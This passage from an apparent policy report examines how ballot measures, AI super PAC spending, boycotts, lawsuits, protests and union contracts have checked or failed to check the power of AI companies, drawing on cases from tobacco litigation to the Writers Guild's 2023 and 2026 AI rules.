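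Supporters of the tax faced division on their own side as well as a disadvantage in money. The Democratic Party and the state federation of labour backed it, but Newsom, the California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood opposed it. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the federation, said this opposition made the measure harder to pass than if supporters had faced only billionaires. John Matsusaka, an economist who studies direct democracy, told CalMatters that money does not change people's views on issues such as abortion, but that campaigns can use it to exploit uncertainty. He added that voters start to listen to counterarguments when their own side is divided. Proposition 40 was vulnerable to such a campaign because it was a new kind of tax with disputed effects.

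In contests that cost far less than California's, Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted a graduated income tax with a rate of 8.4% above the same level. California also extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. All of these measures taxed income, which is already a familiar target, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of proposing an unfamiliar kind of tax. In *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results* (2026), Byrne reports that proposals to raise or extend taxes in California and Colorado won a smaller share of the vote than the Democratic candidates did. Some Democratic voters evidently disliked tax increases, even where nobody spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade them.

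The opponents also won on Proposition 42, which Building a Better California put on the ballot and which passed with just over 51% of the vote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026), it was a "poison pill", designed to cancel the billionaire tax if both passed and Proposition 42 got more votes. It bars new taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, which would include most of what the owners of an AI company have. Legislators cannot override it. The union says it may try again in 2028, but it would also have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42.

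AI companies can write ballot measures too. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) describes OpenAI's own California initiative on safety controls for companion chatbots, released in December 2025. It would have required regular reporting and stronger protections, particularly for minors. A company that drafts a measure decides what to leave out, and it can more easily afford to collect signatures in a state of almost 40 million people than a group of neighbours can.

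### AI money in the congressional races

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence AI policy in the same midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Public First formed some months later to oppose it. The figures below come mainly from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit and from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

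| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Notable funders | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
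| Primary of Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

A tracker that Stan cites counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The networks' totals probably include other spending, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into Florida's race for governor.

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these win rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Just before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest of these races, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina.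 She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Donations to a safe candidate can still buy goodwill, and the experiment on meetings with congressional offices suggests that donors get easier access. But donations do not guarantee agreement. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate, publicly supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

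The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's law on the companies that train the most capable AI models. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Nearly twice as much of this money supported Bores as opposed him, and he finished second. Leading the Future could claim a victory, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose a candidate who opposes regulation.

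The attack may also have hurt its funders. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. If Leading the Future hoped to deter other legislators from writing such laws, those two victories weaken the threat.

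However, the industry does not need to win many races to block new federal rules. A federal law must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election.

Public First raises a different problem because it opposes an industry group partly with money from inside the industry. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a linked non-profit, on condition that none of it goes to elections. Such a company may prefer rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals. In this case the interests overlap, since Wiener's law on frontier developers also binds Anthropic. Voters who worry about concentrated power would still do better with a campaign that could survive the loss of its largest donor.

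### What research says about campaign money

*Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2011) found that spending on either side had a strong effect on California propositions from 1976 to 2004. Earlier studies had found that money could defeat a ballot measure but did little to pass one. The paper argues that those results were misleading because supporters spend most when their measure is in trouble, so heavy spending is associated with defeat even if each dollar helps. To avoid this problem, it uses a statistical method that isolates changes in spending unrelated to a measure's chances. *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (Stratmann, 2006) compared television advertising across California's media markets and found that supporters' advertisements worked at least as well as opponents'.

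So the imbalance probably hurt Proposition 40. The measure lost by 5.6 points, so it would have passed if about three voters in a hundred had switched. A ten-to-one advantage could plausibly have moved that many, but so could the governor's opposition. No study has separated the two effects.

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Most voters already know which party they prefer. The paper did find effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where party labels don't decide people's votes. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that advertising matters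 more in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. The super PACs therefore had good reason to concentrate on primaries, even though they misjudged the most expensive one.

Money also has less effect when voters know who is paying. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance measures, and the insurance industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters leaving polling places in Los Angeles County. Those who knew little about the measures' details but knew what the industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters. The industry's preferred measures failed, and a measure it opposed passed. The data-centre votes fit this pattern, because residents knew who wanted to build and could see the site. Proposition 40 was harder to judge this way, because teachers and doctors opposed it alongside the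 billionaires.

### Changing the balance

American law rules out the most direct remedy, a limit on the money in ballot-measure campaigns. The Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) that states cannot ban companies from spending on ballot measures, and in 1981 it struck down a limit on donations to ballot-measure committees. Britain does cap referendum spending, and each lead campaign in the 2016 vote on European Union membership could spend £7 million. Vote Leave broke its limit, and the Electoral Commission fined it £61,000 two years later. A cap prevents one side from outspending the other ten to one, but a small, late fine does not deter a campaign that expects to win.

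American law still has disclosure rules for political spending, and there is some evidence that disclosure works. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) reports an experiment in which an attack ad from an unknown group was more persuasive than the same attack from a candidate. Giving people information about the group's donors removed most of that advantage. This matters for AI super PACs, whose names don't reveal who funds them. Disclosure would have mattered less for Proposition 40, because newspapers had reported Brin's role for months.

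In 2015, Seattle voters approved "democracy vouchers" to give ordinary people more money to contribute to campaigns, and the city first used them in its 2017 elections. Each eligible resident receives four $25 vouchers and can give them to candidates for city office who accept limits on spending and private donations. *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (Griffith and Noonen, 2022) compared Seattle with similar cities and estimated that the program raised total contributions by 53%, the number of donors by about 350% and the number of candidates by 86%, and made incumbents less likely to win.

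Only a small minority of Seattle residents use their vouchers, and the scheme does not restrict spending by outside groups. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee active in the city council elections, although most of the candidates the committee backed lost. Vouchers also go only to candidates. A city or state that wanted to help residents petition for a ballot measure would have to extend vouchers to ballot measures, and Seattle's results do not show how that would work.

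## What can campaigns, lawsuits and protests achieve?

Citizens in 27 American states, and in most countries, cannot write a law and put it on the ballot. They can still press a company or a government that does not want to change. A campaign makes it harder for the target to do nothing, for instance by damaging a company's reputation. In a lawsuit, a judge can make a company hand over its files, pay damages or stop what it is doing. A protest can draw attention to an issue, bring new people into a movement and change how people vote. Of the three, only a lawsuit can end in an order that the target has to obey, but almost anyone can join a campaign or a march.

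### Can protests change votes?

Large protests tend to happen where many voters already agree with the protesters, so a politician who sides with them might have done so anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to address this problem. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 Americans attended more than 500 rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Fewer people turn out in the rain, and once researchers account for how often it rains in each place in April, whether it rained that day is a matter of luck.

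Places that stayed dry on the day of the rallies later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. An extra 0.1% of the population at the rallies raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. When the researchers repeated the calculation with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date produced an effect as large. To estimate the effect per protester, they assumed that rain mattered only by keeping people at home. If it also shortened the television coverage, each protester mattered less than estimated, though the rallies as a whole would still have had an effect.

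The rallies' effect on members of Congress did not fade with time, which suggests that members were responding to more than the size of one day's crowd. Strangers who met at the rallies later set up local groups that held regular meetings and raised money.

Most protests seem to achieve much less. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, examined 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. The protests prompted a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on opinion, voting intentions or legislation. Only the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd were an exception, increasing support for the Democratic Party and leading to more legislative activity on race. Because Gethin and Pons used a database of nearly every American protest in those years, their result is a better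 guide to what an ordinary march will do than the Tea Party, which shows what is possible when organisers turn a crowd into lasting local groups.

A protest's effect also depends on its tactics. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5% more of the vote. Using rainfall again, Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. News coverage explains much of the difference, because reporters treated attacks on peaceful marchers as a story about rights and riots as one about order. Civil rights organisers often scheduled protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news.

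Public attention can also fade quickly. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. A movement therefore benefits from having a bill ready before public attention rises.

### When the target is a government

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had begun and ended since 1900, about 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign succeeded if it reached its goal within a year of its peak.

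Peaceful movements attract more people from more parts of society than violent ones, so they are more likely to win over people the government depends on. Serbian security forces refused to fire on demonstrators in 2000, and white business owners in South Africa spoke out against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. But movements choose their methods and may stay peaceful where they already expect to win, so peaceful methods may not explain the whole gap in success rates. Chenoweth reports that the gap remains after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, which partly answers this objection.

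Since 2010, however, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones. Governments have become better at infiltrating and dividing movements, but Chenoweth attributes the decline more to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements also rely too heavily on demonstrations and neglect general strikes and mass disobedience, which disrupt a government more.

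These campaigns had much larger aims than a law on AI, so their success rates do not predict how a campaign for regulation would fare. They are more relevant to the extreme form of power concentration, but the fourth test is a serious problem there, because an AI-enabled coup would replace the soldiers and officials whom a peaceful movement needs to win over.

### When boycotts make companies concede

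Brayden King of Northwestern University analysed 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The target's share price fell by half a percent on average after the boycott announcement, and by about 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

Companies that gave in to boycotts rarely did so because of lost sales. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, because people keep buying out of habit or were never customers. Media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. His earlier paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen. Targeted firms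 also cut their campaign contributions, and politicians return a larger share of the money.

The success rate of one in four is probably too high for boycotts in general, because all 133 had already appeared in a major national newspaper and most boycotts never do. King also suggested in 2017 that so many boycotts were competing for attention that companies might do better to wait them out. Spending by customers who approve of what a company did may also make up for the loss of those who leave. *Consuming Values* (2026), a brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, covers 116 cases in which companies took controversial social positions. Customers who most agreed with the position spent significantly more, while those most opposed spent less.

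The largest consumer boycott over AI began in late February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later, with similar limits. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

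The ChatGPT boycott campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, but this included people who shared boycott messages as well as those who cancelled (Farrant 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Within days the figure had reached 2.5 million, which combined pledges, social media posts and data on app use (The Business Standard, *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*). Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million users. Claude's rise to the top of the US app rankings is better evidence that some people switched.

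In response, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had rushed the announcement and would add wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans. This fits King's research, since OpenAI was famous and receiving heavy, hostile coverage. The new wording binds OpenAI and the department, but the boycotters have no way to enforce it. The boycott also moved customers from one leading AI company to another, which does little to reduce concentration in an industry where three companies supply most of the AI that businesses use.

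### What the tobacco lawsuits did

Cigarette companies won nearly all of the hundreds of lawsuits that smokers and their families brought between the 1950s and the early 1990s. They outspent the plaintiffs and told juries that smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994 a former paralegal, Merrell Williams, leaked thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. The heads of seven tobacco companies had just told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

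That May, Mississippi sued the industry to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers who could not afford care. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. Mississippi's outside lawyers worked for a share of any winnings, so the companies could not easily exhaust the state's budget. Other states filed similar suits. Minnesota's suit forced the industry to produce tens of millions of pages of internal documents, and its 1998 settlement put them in archives open to the public.

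In November 1998 the remaining 46 states signed a joint settlement with the tobacco companies. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, and close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group. Some of the money paid for a national campaign against teenage smoking.

Cigarette prices rose by about 45 cents a pack almost immediately after the tobacco settlement. The share of American high school seniors who had smoked in the previous month fell from 36.5% in 1997 to about 24% in 2003. Taxes and smoke-free laws also contributed to that fall. The economists Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon estimated that by 2002 the settlement had reduced smoking by about 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% or less among most other adults.

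The states spent only a few percent of the tobacco settlement money on preventing smoking. Many borrowed against future payments, which gave them a financial interest in continued cigarette sales. The settlement also led states to require smaller manufacturers that had not signed it to pay into special accounts, which protected the big companies from cheaper rivals. The biggest, Philip Morris, later supported federal regulation of tobacco while several competitors opposed it. A similar settlement with AI companies could change their conduct but leave the same few companies in charge.

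The 1998 tobacco settlement came 34 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report that smoking causes lung cancer. Lawsuits that take decades would not help much if AI advances as quickly as some researchers expect.

### Two campaigns against weapons

The nuclear freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. That November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot, although none could bind the federal government. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election, and the two countries never adopted the freeze.

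They did agree in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some historians credit the movement with pushing Reagan towards negotiation, while others credit the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or Reagan's own military build-up. The protests plausibly made talks more attractive to a president facing re-election, but nobody can separate their effect from Gorbachev's.

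The campaign against landmines got a binding treaty. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and five years later more than 120 countries signed a ban on using, making, storing or trading anti-personnel mines. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million of them. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw out of fear of Russia.

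A ban on advanced AI would face a harder version of this problem. Many countries could give up landmines without waiting for the largest armies, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover the countries where the leading companies train their models.

### Lawsuits against AI companies

By early 2026, courts and settlements had imposed real obligations on several AI companies, mostly over copyright, privacy and harm to children.

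| Case | Binding result | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic, US, 2025 | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy its pirated copies | Training on books that the company had bought, which the judge had ruled lawful |
| People whose photos Clearview AI collected, US, 2025 | A judge approved a settlement that gives them a 23% stake in the facial-recognition company | The company's database of faces |
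| GEMA, a music rights society, against OpenAI, Germany, 2025 | A Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs and to pay damages | Almost everything else the model does; OpenAI could also appeal |
| Families against Character.AI and Google, US, January 2026 | The companies agreed to settle on terms that they did not disclose | The legal question of who is liable when a chatbot contributes to a death |

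Anthropic's payment was the largest, but the company had just raised $13 billion and could afford it. A small developer that had used the same pirated books might have gone bankrupt. The Clearview settlement may work against the people it compensates, because their shares are worth more if the company sells more facial recognition. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to it. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, in 2022, did more to limit Clearview's power by barring it from selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States.

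The Character.AI cases began with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her case. The company had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which the judge was not prepared to accept at such an early stage. In October the company said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued it over his suicide. Both companies also faced pressure from legislators and regulators. No court ordered these changes, so the companies could reverse them.

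Lawsuits do not always succeed. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of the photo agency Getty Images' claims against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, partly because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

The AI lawsuits fall furthest short of the tobacco lawsuits in what they have made public. In the New York Times's copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The newspaper's lawyers can study the conversations but the public cannot, and OpenAI objected that even sharing them with the lawyers would violate its users' privacy. Internal safety tests and messages between executives would be more useful to voters and raise fewer privacy concerns. A state that sues an AI company could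 refuse to settle unless the company publishes these records, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies.

Lawsuits also need a plaintiff with a specific injury, such as an author or a bereaved parent. Nobody can sue a company simply for becoming too powerful. State attorneys general have wider powers over charities, however, and used them in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring.

### Letters and marches

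Public letters about AI have attracted tens of thousands of signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement had 71,390 signatures as of July 2026.

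The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. This range makes it harder for politicians to dismiss the idea as eccentric. Signing takes almost no effort, though, and no government has enacted the prohibition. Letters by AI company staff differ because the signatories know the systems from the inside and may risk their jobs by signing.

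Marches about AI are small. PauseAI (2026), a campaign group, says that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February, in what it called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. About a year earlier, its British branch had never drawn as many as 50 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The same source lists an open letter signed by 63 UK politicians. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). About 150 gathered there on 14 November, when organisers had announced rallies in some 20 cities, according to the Greek site Zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). Hundreds marched in London again in late November (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*).

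For comparison, the average Tea Party rally drew more than 800 people, and 0.1% of London's population is about 9,000. The AI marches have not yet produced anything binding, but they may still help if, like the Tea Party rallies, they bring together people who go on to organise.

The organisers of Stop the AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco marches, at least have a precise demand. They want the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. This condition addresses the executives' usual objection that a company that stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he would not have joined a march with the vague message that AI is bad.

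It also makes the promise easy to make, because an executive could expect that some competitor, perhaps in China, will never agree. The promise would be voluntary, and somebody would have to check whether other companies had stopped. By November the group was asking the American and Chinese presidents for a treaty banning superintelligence, which could include inspections. Such a treaty would handle verification better than a voluntary promise, but it would be much harder to get.

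### Stop AI, or change who controls it?

Many of the marchers want to stop advanced AI because they believe it could kill everyone, whoever owns it. Other campaigners care mainly about who owns it and who benefits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes the second view in a 2025 roadmap. It argues that AI is "a fight about power, not progress", and that warnings about human extinction are often disconnected from people's everyday lives.

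The roadmap has five parts. Campaigners should

1. show how the industry works against ordinary people's interests;
2. support workers who organise against harmful uses of AI;
3. push for "zero-trust" rules, which do not rely on companies' good faith;
4. connect researchers with the groups that campaign and write policy;
5. propose public improvements that do not have AI at their centre.

It suggests starting with issues that people can see, such as data centres, software that sets individual prices and wages, and the cuts to federal agencies by DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led. As evidence that local organising works, it cites the Netherlands and Chile, where activism led to a pause in data-centre construction. The Dutch government imposed a temporary halt on very large sites in 2022, and Google said in 2024 that it would rethink a project in Chile because of concerns about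 water. The American data-centre votes of November 2026 fit the institute's advice, since residents turned out over bills and water.

The disagreement is partly factual. If nobody could control a superintelligence, a publicly owned one would be as dangerous as a private one. If superintelligence is far off or impossible, campaigners who warn of it are focusing on the wrong danger and helping companies advertise how powerful their products are. Truthout, a left-wing news site, reports a proposal by the writer Gil Durán that the federal government should direct AI development, because nobody would have let private companies build and sell nuclear bombs. The article objects that this argument accepts the industry's hype. Durán concedes that a future far-right president would inherit control of AI development.

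Each approach could also concentrate power. A pause would leave today's leading companies with the best models, and enforcing it would require governments to monitor chips and data centres closely. Public direction would hand AI to officials who might abuse it. A ban on superintelligence, however, would delay the day when rulers no longer need workers and soldiers, which is a reason to support it even for people who doubt that AI will kill anyone. It would not reduce the power that companies already have.

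The two groups want some of the same things. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among its concerns, alongside extinction. At Anthropic's San Francisco offices in November 2026, after the company's stock-market flotation, protesters demanded strict regulation, public accountability and an end to AI systems that improve themselves, according to Africanews' *US* (2026). Truthout cites research on Pennsylvania by the research group Data & Society, which found that opposition to data centres worked best when environmental, immigration and energy groups joined forces. Campaigners who disagree about extinction could cooperate in the same way on lawsuits that force companies to publish their safety records.

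## What can workers and company insiders do?

Staff at AI companies can already read many of the test results and internal messages that campaigners hope courts will make public. They may know which safety tests a model failed and which manager decided to release it anyway. They also have bargaining power, because few people can train the most capable models and rival companies would hire them. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that executives fear staff will decide their employer is in the wrong and leave. He calls the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" for the effort involved, but he is trying to recruit people to apply more of it, so his verdict needs checking against particular cases.

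Workers in other industries have leverage while their employers introduce AI, because the employers still need people. A union can withhold its members' work until the employer agrees to rules for AI.

### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. It had asked for a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice's *The Hollywood writers strike is over and yes studios can use AI*.

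The contract that ended the strike makes AI a poor way to save money on writers, without banning it. The Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms. AI output does not count as literary material, the category on which writers' credit and pay depend. A studio that generates a script with AI and hires a writer to fix it must tell the writer that AI produced the script. It must also treat that person as the first writer, so it cannot pay only a rewrite fee. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but studios cannot require them to. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology quoted in Fortune (2023), hoped other creative industries would copy the deal.

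Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from the union. Henerson (2026) reports in the union's magazine that the union met with every major studio, as the contract provides, and saw no evidence that they were using AI to generate scripts. The rules may have deterred the studios, or the models may not have been good enough for the studios to want to use them. Breaches would also be hard to spot, since a writer who receives an undisclosed AI draft may never learn that AI wrote it.

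The 2023 contract left open whether anyone may train AI on writers' scripts. Studios usually own the copyright, so writers cannot easily sue. In December 2024 the union urged the studios to sue AI companies, arguing that the studios hold some of the writers' rights in trust and have a duty to defend them, according to TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies*. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney six months later, but they may not have needed the union's prompting, since they had valuable characters of their own to protect.

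The writers' 2026 contract keeps the 2023 rules and adds that a studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers (Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*). Writers did not get a veto or a guaranteed share of the money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

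The union had other priorities. Its health fund was short of money, so the union accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one in return for higher contributions, according to Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. American union contracts usually rule out strikes during their term, so the writers probably can't use their strongest means of pressure until May 2030, which is a long time in AI. Screen Daily reports that only 4,738 members voted on the deal, compared with about 9,000 in 2023.

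The actors' union also signed for four years without a strike. Its leaders say the deal protects members against synthetic performers, and more than 90% of voters approved it on a turnout of about 19% (Dalton 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The directors' new agreement reinforces their authority over AI-generated footage, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. The memory of the 2023 strikes may have helped these unions keep what they had, but they did not win much control over AI training.

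### A newsroom that switched off its AI

Journalists at the news organisation Politico won a similar clause in their first union contract in 2024. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering needed human oversight and had to meet Politico's ethical standards.

Politico then launched two tools without doing so. One published live summaries of political events, including the 2024 Democratic convention, and the other wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. Nobody edited their output, and both made factual errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract (NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025)). After months of talks, the company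 agreed to shut down the report writer and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

Both accounts come from the union. Still, an outside arbitrator enforced a rule on AI against an employer that had ignored it, which no open letter has achieved. The ruling took 15 months, and the clause promises only notice and talks, so a more careful employer could comply and still introduce the tools. The clause doesn't guarantee jobs either. The union said it represented more than 270 journalists there in December 2025, and more than 225 in a later announcement.

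### Moderators who organised too late

Content moderators at TikTok, who remove violent and illegal videos, tried to organise when the company could already do much of their work with software. In Berlin, TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs and give the work to AI or outside contractors (Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025)). Staff struck for a day in July 2025 under the slogan "We trained your machines – pay us what we deserve!" They demanded severance worth three years' salary and an extra year's notice, but management refused to negotiate, according to a union statement in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025). When they struck again in September, they were bargaining over the terms of their departure.

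TikTok moderators in London planned to vote on 29 August 2025 on whether to form a union. On 22 August, the company told them it would cut hundreds of jobs (Wootton-Cane, *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*). About 400 moderators had lost their jobs by Christmas, and three former employees have taken TikTok to an employment tribunal. TikTok calls the claim baseless and says the cuts were part of a global reorganisation (Antena 3, *Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian). The tribunal could award compensation if it decides that TikTok acted to stop the union, but the company no longer needs most of these workers. When the moderators sued, TikTok said its systems automatically removed 91% of rule-breaking content. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) gives a figure above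 97% for the second quarter of 2026.

The writers and journalists had contracts before AI could do much of their work. The moderators had no contract, and their decisions may have helped train the systems that replaced them. Unions in other occupations therefore have good reason to negotiate AI clauses early, even if the first versions are weak.

### When AI company staff refuse

Google's employees won the best-known victory, over the company's work on Project Maven. This was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen later resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir.

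In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, less than seven years after making it. Two executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. By then staff had less power to object. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people over sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel. The pledge was also only company policy, so executives could change it without staff agreement. If staff had won it in a union contract, Google would have had to bargain before dropping it.

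In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same leverage to protect their chief executive. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The result has lasted, but it weakened the only body that could dismiss the company's leader. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have valued the company at about $86 billion, and staff pressure is not a reliable way to spread power when employees profit from their employer's success.

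During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter accusing officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. Staff at one company can refuse a contract, but stopping the work requires staff at every company to refuse.

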